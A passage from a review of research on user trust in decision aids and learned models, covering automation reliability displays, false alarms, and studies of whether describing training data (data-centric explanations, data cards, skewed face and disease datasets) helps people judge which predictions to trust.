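Operators have to remember a briefing and recognise when it applies. A display can do some of this for them. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, point out that operators often know only a system's overall reliability, which makes it hard to decide case by case whether to follow its advice. They studied a neural-network decision aid for helping pilots detect and handle icing in flight. Pilots' trust was better calibrated when a display continually showed the system's confidence in its ability to do its task, along with the recent trend, than when they had only information about its overall reliability.

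Of the older aids described here, this one is most like the models courts and banks use, because it also learned from examples. But the display showed the system's estimate of its own performance, not where its training data were thin.

Researchers working for Canada's defence department studied this problem using combat identification systems, which help soldiers avoid firing on their own side. A device on the soldier's rifle sends a signal to a target, and if the target is a friendly soldier, a transponder on their helmet replies. If there is no reply, the target may be an enemy or a friend whose transponder isn't working, so the soldier needs to know how often a target that doesn't reply is a friend.

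Bryant (2009), in *Combat Identification (15au)*, summarises three experiments on the effects of system reliability. Participants' trust didn't necessarily match the system's reliability, but it still guided how they used the system. In the third experiment, showing reliability through a graphic that degraded increased participants' *sensitivity* (their ability to tell targets apart, as opposed to their readiness to give one answer). Participants also relied on the system more appropriately when reliability information was part of the main display than when it was separate.

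This result favours putting information next to the prediction it concerns. A chart of the whole training set usually appears elsewhere, such as in a manual or on another screen. However, the participants saw reliability directly and did not have to infer it from a description of data.

Short's own experiments, with 208 and 163 participants, show why the cause of an error matters. Participants decided whether to close a school, which was the right choice if at least six inches of snow fell. They received forecasts that were 70% or 90% reliable, and some also saw the raw data behind them. In the first experiment, errors arose because weather is hard to predict, so the raw data agreed with the forecast even when the forecast was wrong. In the second, errors came from faulty calculations, so participants who saw the data could detect some of them by comparing it with the forecast.

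Higher reliability led to more trust, more dependence and better accuracy. The raw data tended to help most when reliability was low, though Short describes this only as a trend. Short also summarises an experiment by Gegoff and colleagues (2024) in which people received advice on missions with uncrewed vehicles. Similarly, greater transparency increased accuracy and reduced disuse when the advice was 65% reliable, but not when it was 90% reliable.

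Short's participants also relied too little on the more reliable forecasts, so making them even warier would have led them to make fewer correct decisions.

The raw data in these experiments were about the coming snowfall, while training data are about past cases. But neither can help users foresee errors that come from chance.

### How false alarms wear down responses

A warning can be accurate by ordinary standards and still be wrong most of the time. Suppose an alarm detects 90% of faults and also sounds in 10% of checks where there is no fault. How much an alarm means then depends on how common faults are:

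| Faults per 1,000 checks | Real alarms | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 99 | 8% |
| 100 | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 500 | 450 | 50 | 90% |

When faults are rare, an operator who investigates every alarm will find nothing 11 times out of 12. If each investigation takes five minutes, the operator spends an hour on average for each real fault. Ignoring the alarm is then reasonable if an undetected fault would do less harm than losing an hour's work. But even when a fault would do much more harm, an operator who has found nothing many times in a row may start to respond slowly or not at all, even to real alarms, because they sound the same as false ones.

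Designers can reduce false alarms by making the alarm less sensitive, but it will then miss more faults. False alarms make operators doubt the alarm when it sounds, whereas misses make them doubt it when it is silent, so they start checking for faults themselves.

The effect also appears outside control rooms. In a study by Kahn and Luce (2003), which Short cites, mammography patients who imagined receiving a false positive said they would trust the test less and delay having it again. Patients may overstate how they would react to a real false positive, but delaying the next test could leave a cancer undetected.

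Warnings about unfamiliar cases could have the same problem. In the court example, if every defendant under 25 triggered a warning, two-thirds of the predictions with warnings would be correct. Users who think the warning means "this prediction is wrong" would consider most of the warnings false alarms, even though each one accurately described the data.

### What carries over to learned models

The controllers in Masalonis's experiment had to remember one condition in which the tool was less reliable, and they could recognise it by comparing an aircraft's path with its flight plan. Masalonis knew about this condition and could tell them. A learned model may fail on any of thousands of combinations of attributes, and its designers may not know which ones. If its training data simply includes nobody under 25, its users are in a similar position to the controllers. A short briefing is much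 less likely to help if the data lacks young people with many prior arrests and no failures to appear.

An overall reliability figure can also hide conditions in which an aid is much less reliable. Monfort (2017), in *Performance, trust, and workload in an automation-aided visual search task*, cites earlier meta-analyses that found automated aids help performance when they are more than about 70% reliable and interfere with it below that. The court's model, at 83%, is above this threshold overall but below it for defendants under 25. The threshold is an average across very different studies, and Monfort warns against applying it to a particular task without further research. Still, the finding is a reason to report reliability separately for each group where the numbers exist.

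Pilots also tend to get feedback sooner than judges do. A pilot who follows advice about icing can often see within minutes whether it worked. A judge may wait months to learn whether a released defendant came to court, and never learns what a detained defendant would have done. Lee and See describe a study of workers adapting to new technology, in which trust came first from trial and error, then from understanding how the technology worked, and finally from faith. A judge who gets little feedback can't learn much by trial and error, and so has to rely on understanding from the start.

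Experience with automation also matters. Dzindolet and colleagues tested students, but Lee and See cite research in which pilots, who were used to automation, trusted it and relied on it more than students did. Results from students may therefore be a poor guide to how professionals respond, and those from pilots may not apply to someone who sees a risk score twice a year.

Ku and colleagues (2025), in another study that Short cites, found evidence that the trust people report is a better predictor of how much they depend on an aid when their workload is low. A loan officer reviewing one file at a quiet bank may therefore act on trust more consistently than a pilot who is doing several things at once.

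Conditions can also change after a briefing. In *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026) argue that people need to keep adjusting their trust as a system's performance fluctuates or its advice conflicts with other information. A fixed description of training data can't prompt this adjustment.

In one respect, users of learned models may have more to gain from being told when an aid fails than many participants in automation experiments, because a learned model's errors may cluster on cases unlike its training data. Experimenters often make an aid fail at random, which leaves participants no pattern to learn.

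But a controller who doubts the tool can check whether the aircraft's paths will conflict, while a judge who doubts a risk score may have only the seven attributes the model used.

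## Describing the whole training set to users

A description of the whole training set is the hardest form of disclosure to use. It is fairly easy to produce, though, because the designer doesn't need outcome data on new cases or software that compares each case with past ones. Most research on showing such descriptions to ordinary users comes from one group at the University of Manitoba.

### From developers' datasheets to a page for users

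In 2018, Gebru and colleagues proposed that every machine learning data set come with a *datasheet*, a document that answers standard questions about why the data set exists, what it contains, how people collected the data, which uses suit it, and who distributes and maintains it. Datasheets are for developers, who might otherwise train a model on data that don't fit the model's purpose.

Anik and Bunt (2021), in *Data-Centric Explanations*, adapted datasheets for people who use the finished system. Full datasheets were too long and partly too technical for this purpose. Anik's (2020) master's thesis on the same project, also titled *Data-Centric Explanations*, describes picking the questions that seemed most relevant to users, grouping them, and revising the selection with feedback from specialists in human-computer interaction. The selection therefore reflects what the researchers and specialists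 thought users would want to know, which may differ from what would help users predict a model's errors.

Anik and Bunt also tried flowcharts, infographics and short summaries. They chose a question-and-answer format because it let people in pilot tests go straight to the topics that interested them.

In one scenario, participants imagined they were judges who received the same explanation with every bail recommendation, whether the defendant was 19 or 50.

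### What the user sees

The opening screen lists five categories of information, and each one expands into questions with short answers. For the bail system, Anik based the answers on the Florida criminal records that ProPublica had published, with some changes and additions:

| Category | What it covers | Some of the answers for the bail system |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Amount of data, source, processing and labelling | 11,757 defendants with about 80,000 criminal records; only people assessed before trial; each labelled with a risk score from 1 to 10 |
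| Demographics | Gender, age, race and country | 79% male; 21% under 25; 50% African-American, 35% Caucasian, 9% Hispanic, 0.5% Asian, 0.34% Native American |
| Recommended usage | Suitable and unsuitable uses | Estimating the risk of reoffending in the US, preferably in Florida |
| Potential issues | Known errors and sensitive content | Wrong names or birth dates had linked some people to the wrong records; the error rate was 3.75% in a sample of 400 |
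| General information | Dates, earlier uses, consent and updates | Records from 2013 and 2014; no individual consent; no updates |

A judge could learn from this that the data come from one county in Florida and are several years old, which matters to a court elsewhere. People under 25 make up about a fifth of the data, so a 19-year-old isn't clearly unusual, although the age band doesn't separate 19-year-olds from 24-year-olds.

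The percentages are less helpful for judging whether a group has enough data. Native Americans appear only as 0.34%, which is about 40 people. If about half of them had a high-risk label, an estimate of that share would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. Under the same assumption, the margin would be about two points for the 2,421 women and one point for the 9,336 men. A reader looking for lopsided bars would probably still worry about the women first, because the imbalance between men and women is the most visible.

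The answer about labelling is also important and easy to overlook. A risk score is itself an estimate, so a model trained to reproduce such scores will repeat their mistakes, even for defendants who closely resemble those in the training data. The judge could work this out from the page, but only by asking what the label measures and how that differs from whether someone reoffended.

The page gives no accuracy figure for the model, either overall or for any group. Its only error rate concerns mistakes in the records.

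### Seventeen interviews

Anik and Bunt first showed an early version to 17 people, recruited through posters on a university campus and personal contacts. Twelve described themselves as technical and five as non-technical, and two were experts in machine learning. In interviews, participants discussed automated decisions, looked at the prototype, and rated each piece of information for clarity and usefulness.

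All 17 participants liked the idea, and 16 thought such explanations could affect their trust. Nine had not known that machine learning systems could have problems with fairness. One of them reasoned that computers are accurate and so must be fair. But once the subject came up, 11 of the 17 suggested that careless data collection could cause unfairness. One participant who had never worked with machine learning explained that if only 10% of the faces in a data set belonged to non-white people, the program would have much less data about them to learn from. Disclosure relies on people making this inference, and at least some people can make it without training.

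The two experts had reservations. One worried that a category called "issues" would lead people to complain about the data whether or not the system was unfair. If that happened, disclosure would lower trust in sound predictions as well as weak ones.

Most participants (14) thought the prototype covered enough, while three found it shallow. Anik and Bunt expanded almost every answer and added information about who had labelled the data. They removed the questions about who created, paid for and maintains the data set, because participants understood the answers but gave them low ratings for usefulness.

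### Four imagined systems

The second study tested the revised version on 27 people aged 18 to 54, recruited online and by word of mouth. It counted anyone with some experience of machine learning, even one course, as an expert, and nine people qualified. Eight others had a background in computing or engineering but no machine learning experience, and ten had neither.

Each participant read about four systems in random order. One recommended bail decisions, one recognised facial expressions, one recommended which students a university should admit, and one identified people from their voices. After each description, participants explored the explanation and then answered a questionnaire. At the end, Anik interviewed them for 40 to 60 minutes.

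The bail and facial-expression explanations contained what Anik and Bunt call red flags: unbalanced demographics, fairly small samples and known problems with the data. The explanations for admissions and voices described relatively balanced data. Median ratings differed as follows:

| Rating (possible range) | Balanced data | Data with red flags |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the system (6–42) | 31 | 26.5 |
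| Fairness of the system (4–28) | 22.5 | 17.5 |
| Fairness of its training (1–7) | 5 | 4.5 |
| Comfort with the system (1–7) | 5 | 4 |
| Explanation gave an idea of the data (1–7) | 6 | 6 |
| Explanation prompted reflection on training (1–7) | 6 | 6 |

The first four differences were statistically significant, and the last two were not. The drop in trust is equivalent to going from about 5.2 to 4.4 on a seven-point scale. Participants seem to have become somewhat more doubtful without rejecting the systems.

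It is unclear how much of this drop came from the data, because participants saw red flags only for bail and facial expressions, and balanced data only for admissions and voices. Someone who dislikes the idea of a computer advising on bail might rate that system lower whatever its training data. Showing half the participants flawed bail data and balanced admissions data, and the other half the reverse, would have separated the two effects. To cover more scenarios, Anik and Bunt also left out a condition with no explanation, so the study can't show whether explaining balanced data raises trust or leaves it unchanged.

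The interviews provide some evidence that the content of the explanations mattered. All 27 participants said the explanations had affected their trust, and 22 attributed this to specific information. The other five trusted the systems more merely because someone had provided an explanation, which they took as a sign of openness. Even an explanation that revealed many problems with the training data might have increased their trust.

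Eighteen participants named demographics as the most influential category. Twelve said the charts gave them a clear picture of possible biases in the data. Fourteen considered information about data collection important, and sixteen said that information about errors affected their confidence.

Twenty-one participants found the explanations at least somewhat helpful for judging fairness. Six thought the explanations were not enough, and three of those, all experts, wanted to know which factors drove the system's decisions. A reader can learn from such explanations who is in the training set without learning which attributes the model uses.

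Expertise made no significant difference to any rating, but the groups were too small to rule out a difference. Median trust was 31.5 among the experts and 26.75 among people with only a computing background. That gap is slightly larger than the gap between balanced and flawed data, which was significant because each participant rated both kinds.

### No predictions to accept or reject

Neither study measured reliance on individual predictions. Participants in the second study imagined being a judge or an admissions officer and rated the system, but did not decide whether to release a defendant or admit a student. Anik and Bunt name the lack of behavioural data as a key limitation.

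The studies could not measure trust calibration either. The systems were hypothetical, so they had no record of correct and incorrect predictions to compare with people's trust. Anik's web summary of the project, *Does Transparency About Training Data Change How Users Trust AI?*, nevertheless describes the resulting trust as "calibrated, not inflated" and lists "reliance intentions" among the measures, though the published paper reports no such measure. In the paper, people gave lower trust ratings to the systems with worse data. That is desirable if those data would have produced worse models, but the ratings concern trust in whole systems, not in individual predictions.

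*Investigating Explanations that Target Training Data* (Anik and Bunt, 2021), a workshop paper from the same year, discusses why better evidence is hard to get. Role-play lacks the consequences of real decisions, but a test with a real system requires a documented data set and developers willing to disclose it.

A realistic test could still use an artificial task. Researchers could train a model on the Florida records, give half the participants the explanation, and ask everyone to judge the same defendants with the model's advice. They would then compare how much each group relied on the model in familiar and unfamiliar cases.

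### Sound and unsound conclusions

In a few cases, interview participants used the data to judge how reliable particular predictions were. One noticed that more than 90% of the people in a data set were male and concluded that the results would be more reliable for men than for women. An expert imagined being an applicant from India whom the system had rejected. The expert said that an applicant who found that only 1% of the data came from Indians might suspect that the model had too little data about people like them to learn from.

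These participants compared a case with the data and drew a conclusion about reliability, as the argument for disclosure requires. But they did so while discussing the explanations with an interviewer who had asked about trust and fairness, and a judge with a full list of cases isn't prompted in this way.

Other participants seem to have misunderstood the error rate, treating errors in the data as errors by the system. One beginner called the rate the most useful piece of information, because a system with a "zero percent failure rate" would earn almost complete trust. Another objected that a 3.7% margin of error was far too high for facial recognition. Anik and Bunt don't classify these remarks as mistakes.

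The error rate in a system's training records can be very different from the system's own error rate. Suppose the court's risk score from earlier, which is right 83% of the time, came with an explanation that gave an error rate of 3.75% for its training records. A user who took this for the system's failure rate would expect about 4 wrong predictions in every 100 but get 17. Perfectly accurate records would make the misreading worse, because the user would then expect no wrong predictions.

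Some participants also used rules of thumb that are only loosely related to reliability. One wanted a large sample before considering anything else, but a large sample can still include very few people from a particular group. Another wanted equal numbers of men and women, which isn't necessary if the smaller group is big enough. A third, who had imagined a clever algorithm doing the work, lost confidence on learning that people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, had processed some of the data. Human labelling can be good or bad, so knowing only that people did it is little help in judging whether the model will be right.

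Almost everyone said the explanations were easy to understand. Four of the nine experts expected people without a technical background to struggle, but no beginner reported struggling. Anik and Bunt suggest that experts may underestimate ordinary users. They may be right, but the study relied on participants' own reports of understanding, and the beginner who wanted a zero failure rate would presumably have reported understanding the page too. A stricter test is to vary the racial make-up of the data and then ask people what they noticed.

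### More detail and more trust

Anik and Bunt later proposed using descriptions of training data to study the negative effects of explanations and ways to reduce them. Their position paper for a 2023 workshop, *Understanding and Mitigating the Negative Consequences of Training Dataset Explanations*, set out a research plan and its likely difficulties.

In *Supporting User Critiques of AI Systems via Training Dataset Explanations*, Anik and Bunt (2024) tested whether people could use a description of training data to criticise a system. They gave 39 people information about the data behind an automated hiring system, either as a continuous story or in the question-and-answer format. The format affected which points people emphasised, how accurate their criticisms were and how useful they found the explanation.

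According to Anik's web summary of the experiment, *Does Explanation Presentation Format Affect How Users Assess and Understand AI?*, people who read the story connected several issues and reasoned about the system as a whole. Those given questions and answers made more specific criticisms and felt more in control, but they looked only into problems they already suspected and missed others. If that is right, the question-and-answer format, which pilot participants liked in 2021, has a serious drawback for finding gaps in data, because a judge who doesn't suspect an age gap has no reason to open the page on demographics.

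In the most recent study, *Designing Effective Training Dataset Explanations* (Anik and Bunt, 2026), 32 people assessed AI systems using short and detailed descriptions with the same core content. The detailed versions led to higher ratings of trust, fairness and understanding. They also took more mental effort, but participants preferred them. Revealing the details only on request did not reliably reduce the effort, although it made people feel they had learned more. Anik and Bunt concluded that designers should include detail.

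Anik and Bunt (2026) are more cautious about the same results in their companion paper, *Advancing Pitfall-Aware Explanation Design for Human-Centered AI*. They point out that people who feel well informed may have an *illusion of explanatory depth*, which means they believe they understand something more deeply than they do. Participants read only some parts of the detailed explanations, possibly choosing the parts that supported their first impressions. The short versions sometimes left people uncertain and doubtful.

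That doubt may have been appropriate. A model is equally reliable whether its training data is described briefly or in detail. If the extra detail gives users no new reason to trust the model, a rise in trust brings them closer to the right level only by luck. The study doesn't settle whether this happened. Anik and Bunt tried to measure understanding by checking the accuracy of participants' criticisms, but found this measure limited because people could draw different, defensible conclusions from the same information. Participants also made no consequential decisions, so the study doesn't demonstrate over-reliance, though Anik and Bunt argue that it is a risk.

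Anik and Bunt suggest labelling the explanation with its purpose. In their example, users read that the information can help them assess the data's overall coverage and limits, but cannot be used to verify that an individual prediction is correct or fair. They also recommend giving users a next step, such as inspecting a relevant part of the data, comparing groups or passing the case to someone else. A judge could then look up the records of defendants under 25 instead of relying on memory of a chart.

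### Legal duties to disclose

Some laws now require suppliers to disclose information about training data, but mostly not to the person deciding whether to trust a single prediction. Article 13 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, which include many credit-scoring systems, to give the organisations that deploy them instructions for use that cover the training data where appropriate. This duty does not apply yet. Article 53, which has applied to newly released general-purpose models since August 2025, requires their providers to publish a summary of the content used for training. The summary is for the public, especially people who may want to enforce their rights, such as copyright holders. In the US, a 2024 federal rule required suppliers of certified health-record software to give users access to information about the predictive tools they supply, including who was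 in the training data and how relevant those data are to the place of use. In December 2025, the health department proposed removing this requirement. Of the three, the US rule comes closest to informing the person who receives a prediction. None of them requires suppliers to test whether the disclosures help readers judge which predictions to trust, and Anik and Bunt's experiments did not test these documents either.

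## Whether users notice skewed data and draw the right conclusion

Users can treat a description of training data as evidence of where a model will fail. Five of Anik and Bunt's participants seem to have treated it as a general sign of how careful the model's makers were.

These two uses lead to different decisions. Suppose judges learn that 95% of the defendants in a risk score's training data are men:

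| What a judge concludes | Predictions about men | Predictions about women |
|---|---|---|
| The model had few women to learn from | Trusts them as before | Trusts them less |
| The makers were careless | Trusts them less | Trusts them less |

It is reasonable to treat the training data as a sign of how careful the developers were, because developers who collect balanced data may also test their models more thoroughly. But this changes trust in every prediction equally, so it can't help a judge decide which scores to doubt.

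The communication researchers Cheng Chen and S. Shyam Sundar have run several experiments that help separate these uses. Their participants rated a system's data, its fairness or their own trust in it, but did not decide which of its predictions to follow.

### Accurate labels and trust in the whole system

In *Is this AI trained on Credible Data?*, Chen and Sundar (2023) showed 430 people a website called Emotion Reader AI, which supposedly recognised facial expressions in social media photographs. The website's introduction said that volunteers had labelled nearly 10,000 faces with emotions such as joy and sadness. Participants learned at the end that there was no AI behind the website.

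Participants then saw a sample of labeled happy and sad faces. About half of the participants saw only correct labels, and the rest saw a sample in which half of the labels were wrong. They rated how credible the training data seemed, and about a third then went straight to questions about trust. Another third first saw the system classify two White and two Black faces correctly, and the remaining third first saw it classify both White faces correctly and both Black faces incorrectly.

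Accurate labels raised the perceived credibility of the data by 3.15 points on a seven-point scale. Each extra point of credibility went with 0.63 points more "behavioural trust", which is Chen and Sundar's term for a person's stated willingness to act on the system's output. Multiplying the two figures gives about 2 points, which is the effect of accurate labels on behavioural trust by way of credibility. Chen and Sundar calculated similar effects for cognitive trust (a belief that the system is competent and reliable) and affective trust (an emotional bond with it). The effects depended on what participants had seen the system do. These are the figures for people who had watched a video of a crowd worker labelling faces:

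| Effect of accurate labels on | No performance shown | All four faces right | Both Black faces wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive trust | +1.35 | +0.66 | +0.04 |
| Affective trust | +1.60 | +1.29 | +1.08 |
| Behavioural trust | +2.32 | +1.78 | +1.39 |

After participants saw the system misclassify both Black faces, accurate labels no longer led them to rate it as more competent. But participants who had seen accurate labels still said they were more willing to act on its output. The labels gave them little reason for this, because correct labels on a sample of faces don't show that the data include enough Black faces. The extra willingness seems to be more a response to careful work in general, and Chen and Sundar worry that it could lead to over-reliance.

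Participants were right to distrust the badly labelled data, though. The sample had only two emotions, so labels that were right half the time were no better than coin flips, and a model can't learn from them to tell happy faces from sad ones. Few real data sets are that bad, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would respond sensibly to a smaller difference, such as between 98% and 90% correct labels.

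Participants were also hesitant to conclude that the system was biased. Those who saw it fail on both Black faces and neither White face rated its racial bias at 4.07 out of 7 on average, close to the middle of the scale. Some caution is reasonable with only four faces, since two errors made at random would both fall on the Black faces one time in six.

People who had labelled some of the data themselves did not find it significantly more credible. Chen and Sundar had expected that they would, and suspect that the contrast between perfect and half-wrong labels was so strong that other factors could have little effect.

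### A balanced chart as a sign of fairness

*Communicating and combating algorithmic bias* (2024), also by Chen and Sundar, tested disclosures closer to those designers might really use. These were data cards, or short summaries of a data set, for a hiring tool. Bar charts showed either balanced racial groups or a set in which 92% of people came from one group. The experiment also varied the racial diversity of the people who had labelled the data, whether the tool's performance was racially biased, and whether participants could give feedback. The 597 participants were split among 16 combinations of these conditions, with about 37 people in each.

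Diversity in either the data or the labellers led participants to expect a fairer system and to trust it more. According to an earlier abstract on Chen's website, they also expected it to be more accurate. The published paper attributes these effects to the representativeness heuristic, which here means roughly that people who see many groups in a chart assume the system represents everyone.

People do respond to a skewed bar chart when someone has already counted the groups for them. But their response to the labellers' backgrounds suggests that coverage wasn't their main concern, since diverse labellers may make the labels fairer but don't add applicants from missing groups.

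Balancing a dataset without enlarging it leaves fewer examples from the largest group. If a hiring model learns from 1,000 past applicants and 92% belong to one group, it has 920 examples from that group. If the applicants are split equally among four groups, it has 250. A user who judged coverage from a chart of the training data would expect the balanced data to give better predictions for the three smaller groups and, if anything, slightly worse ones for the largest. Ratings of expected fairness and trust in the whole tool can't show whether users reasoned this way.

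The favourable impression also seems to persist after users see a system's bias. Chen and Sundar's 2023 paper cites an earlier version of this study as showing that people who expected a system to be fair could trust it more even after seeing it perform with a racial bias.

### Training images in which race predicts emotion

Three further experiments, by Chen, Sundar and Eunchae Jang, asked whether people notice a skew that nobody has counted for them. *Racial Bias in AI Training Data* (2025) reports the results, and Penn State's *Most users cannot identify AI bias, even in training data* describes the materials. The experiments had 769 participants in total, who saw versions of a prototype that classified facial expressions, along with images from its training data:

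| Experiment | Participants | Training images |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mostly White | Happy faces mostly White, sad faces mostly Black |
| 2 | Mostly White | Only White faces, both happy and sad |
| 3 | Equal numbers of Black and White people | Five versions: happy White and sad Black, happy Black and sad White, all White, all Black, or no link between race and emotion |

The researchers then asked participants whether the system treated every racial group equally. In all three scenarios, most did not report bias. Sundar told Penn State that the most important discovery was that people failed to recognise the link between race and emotion "even when it was staring them in the face".

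The flaws in these images should lead users to different conclusions. If every face in the training data is White, the model may do badly on Black faces, whether happy or sad. If every happy face is White and every sad face is Black, a model could fit the data perfectly by using skin colour and ignoring expression. It would then classify new happy White faces and sad Black faces correctly, but get happy Black faces and sad White faces wrong. A user who understood this would doubt the model when it called a Black person sad or a White person happy.

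A data card wouldn't have helped users notice that flaw. A set of 50 happy White faces and 50 sad Black ones is half White and half Black, and half happy and half sad, so separate bar charts of race and emotion would look balanced. Going by the hiring study, such charts might even make people trust the system more.

The question about equal treatment measured a belief about the whole system, not trust or reliance. Some participants may have missed the pattern in the faces, while others may have seen it but not realised that a model would learn from it, and the question could not distinguish between these explanations. Sundar's remark that people often trust AI to be neutral fits the second. To separate the two, an experimenter would need to ask participants what they noticed about the pictures before asking about the system.

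In the third experiment, Black participants were more likely than White participants to report a bias, often only when the data showed Black people as unhappy. Data with happy Black faces and sad White ones would teach a model an equally bad shortcut, so it should also have worried Black participants if they were checking for any link between race and emotion. They seem to have responded mainly to the negative portrayal of their own group. That objection is reasonable, but someone who reacts to negative portrayals could still miss a skew that is neutral or flattering.

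Seeing the system perform badly had a stronger effect than seeing its training data. Participants who saw it misclassify Black faces and do well on White ones judged it by those errors and, according to Chen, ignored the training data. This is partly reasonable, because errors are more direct evidence of reliability than training data, but disclosure is meant to help users before errors cause harm.

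These results seem to conflict with the labelling experiment, in which participants easily saw that the data were bad. Those who saw perfect labels rated their accuracy at 6.10 out of 7, and those who saw half-wrong labels rated it at 1.77. The explanation may be that a wrong label, such as "sad" on a smiling face, is visible in a single example, while the racial skew appears only when someone compares the races of the happy faces with those of the sad ones. Gaps in training data can likewise be seen only by looking across records, since no single record shows that others are missing.

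### Skews that matter and skews that show

Perhaps the participants in these experiments weren't looking for bias. In other research, experimenters told people to look for it and paid some of them for finding it.

In *Two4Two*, Schuessler, Weiß and Sixt (2021) created images of two imaginary animals built from blocks, which differ in whether their limbs point inwards or outwards. Because the animals are artificial, participants have no prior beliefs about them, and researchers can control which features are linked to each animal. Schuessler and colleagues linked colour and rotation to the type of animal, then showed 30 people with academic degrees a grid of 150 images, sorted by a model's confidence in its classifications. Most (83%) correctly said the model used the limbs, but only 43% identified the colour bias and 47% the rotation bias.

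Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, ran larger studies that show why a visible pattern may not be an important one. In some images, the position of the limbs was so close to the boundary between the two animals that it gave no clue to which one was shown. In these ambiguous images, one animal was more often red and the other more often blue, so a model could use colour to decide. The shape of the blocks was linked to the type of animal only in the clear images, where the limbs already gave the answer.

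Sixt and colleagues measured each feature's influence by changing it and counting how often the model's classification changed. They then asked participants whether the feature was relevant:

| Feature | Classifications that changed | Correct answers, first study | Correct answers, second study (same kind of display) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limb position | 41.7% | 86% | 86% |
| Colour | 7.1% | 49% | 59% |
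| Block shape | 3.9% | 74% | 93% |

The first study had usable data from 43 participants, and 71 people in the second used the same kind of display, a grid of 50 images. Colour influenced the model more than shape did, but far fewer people noticed its influence. Participants could answer only "relevant" or "irrelevant", so the 49% correct for colour is no better than guessing.

The participants' written reasons help explain this. Some thought a relevant feature should have no exceptions, and argued that colour couldn't matter because both animals appeared in blue. Most people who reasoned this way missed the colour bias. Others understood that a feature could make one animal more likely without guaranteeing it, which helped them deal with exceptions.

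Real training data nearly always have exceptions. If 900 of 1,000 homeowners and 700 of 1,000 tenants in a data set repaid their loans, a model can still learn to score tenants lower, even though most of them repaid. All-or-nothing reasoning can't be the whole problem, though, because the data had no exceptions in the versions of the face experiment where every unhappy face was Black.

These participants were better prepared than most users of a model. Sixt and colleagues made them watch tutorial videos and pass comprehension tests, and paid a bonus for each correct answer. The grid also sorted the images by the model's output, which should make patterns easier to see than in an unsorted sample of training data. Both studies measured whether people noticed a bias, not whether they trusted or relied on the model. Sixt and colleagues mention that users in their pilot studies judged a model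 fit for deployment even when they knew it was biased.

### Reliance on a model with skewed data

von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, measured reliance itself. They asked 46 people in the UK to diagnose imaginary patients from ten symptoms, choosing between a cold, influenza and dengue fever. Participants gave a first answer, saw a model's advice and could then change their minds. They did this 60 times with each of two models.

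The two models were trained on similar amounts of data. One model's data had equal numbers of cases of each of the three diseases. The other's had 95,979 cases of dengue and 10,862 of the other two diseases combined. This is an example of *class imbalance*, in which some outcomes are much rarer than others in the training data. On new cases with equal numbers of each disease, the balanced model was right 82% of the time and the skewed model 73%. The skewed model was right 95% of the time on its own training data, but a model that always answered "dengue" would have been right 90% of the time there.

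The skew makes some predictions much more reliable than others. The data contained about 18 cases of dengue for every cold. Suppose a patient's symptoms are three times as common in colds as in dengue. If both diseases are equally common, and we ignore influenza, the odds are 3 to 1 in favour of a cold. A model that learned from the skewed data and combines the evidence by Bayes' rule would instead calculate odds of 6 to 1 in favour of dengue. It would predict a cold only if the symptoms were more than 18 times as common in colds. A user who knew about the skew should therefore doubt the model when it predicts dengue, but take it quite seriously when it predicts a cold.

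Von Felten and colleagues deliberately did not tell participants about the skew, because real-world users rarely have such information. They did describe colds as the most prevalent human disease and dengue as very rare, with only six locally acquired cases in Europe. They also chose the cases so that each model was right on exactly half of those shown.

| | Balanced training data | Skewed training data |
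|---|---|---|
| Wrong first answers corrected after correct advice (RAIR) | 55% | 12% |
| Correct first answers kept against wrong advice (RSR) | 58% | 75% |
| People who relied mainly on themselves | 7 of 46 | 39 of 46 |

With the balanced model, participants changed their answers more often when the advice was right (55%) than when it was wrong (42%). With the skewed model, they mostly kept their own answers and showed no ability to tell right advice from wrong. Von Felten and colleagues suggest that people noticed the one-sided advice and stopped relying on the model, even when it was right.

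Another explanation is that participants used what the researchers had told them. Anyone who believes that dengue is very rare should reject a long series of dengue diagnoses. But the researchers had generated equal numbers of cases of the three diseases, so dengue was far more common in the experiment than their description suggested. Many of the correct predictions that participants rejected were probably of dengue. These rejections counted as under-reliance, although they would usually have been right in a European clinic.

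The skewed model still influenced people who seemed to distrust it. Its advice moved final answers towards dengue, and as the trials went on, participants became more likely to choose dengue even before they saw the advice. Von Felten and colleagues argue that the model's skew gradually worsened participants' *base-rate neglect*, the tendency to give too little weight to how common something is.

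Nobody told participants that the training data was skewed, so the experiment measured how people rely on such a model without help. Von Felten and colleagues propose showing users the make-up of the training data as rows of icons, but they did not test this. Such icons have reduced base-rate neglect in medical decisions. Since most of these participants already rejected the model's advice, the display would have to make users doubt dengue predictions in particular, not just make them suspicious.

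### Would a plain sentence be enough?

One reply to these findings is that users miss the skew because of how the data is presented. Few people would work out from a page of faces that race and emotion are correlated in the data, but anyone can read a sentence explaining this and warning that the system will probably misread happy Black faces.

Sixt and colleagues also tested a display that altered each image step by step until the model's answer changed, so users could see features change within a single image. Of the people who used it, 82% identified the colour bias, compared with 59% of those who used the grid. However, the images' backgrounds also changed slightly, and 21% wrongly decided that the background was relevant, compared with 4% using the grid. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly (84.5% with the new display and 80.8% with the grid).

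Spotting a bias doesn't require much understanding of it either. In *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026) worked with human resources specialists to design a tool for assessing fairness, then tested it on 35 human resources employees and 35 job seekers. They concluded that non-experts could use such tools to identify biases, but the tools need built-in checks on users' understanding before people use them for higher-stakes decisions.

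The content of a disclosure also matters, because a plain sentence about the data still leaves readers to work out the consequence. In *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems* (2026), a survey without charts, participants read that there was three times more training data for one racial group than for another, and then judged whether the model's results were fair. That ratio alone doesn't show whether either group has too little data. Because the survey asked about fairness, it can't show whether the sentence would change how much anyone relies on particular predictions.

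*My Model is Unfair, Do People Even Care?* (Gaba, Kaufman and colleagues, 2023) came closer to testing the effect of telling users the conclusion directly. Participants saw what two models had earned for men and women, then chose which one should invest money. One model returned the same amount to both genders. The other returned more on average but favoured one gender, for example returning 85% to women and 35% to men. Choosing a model is closer to relying on it than rating it is, although participants' pay didn't depend on their choice.

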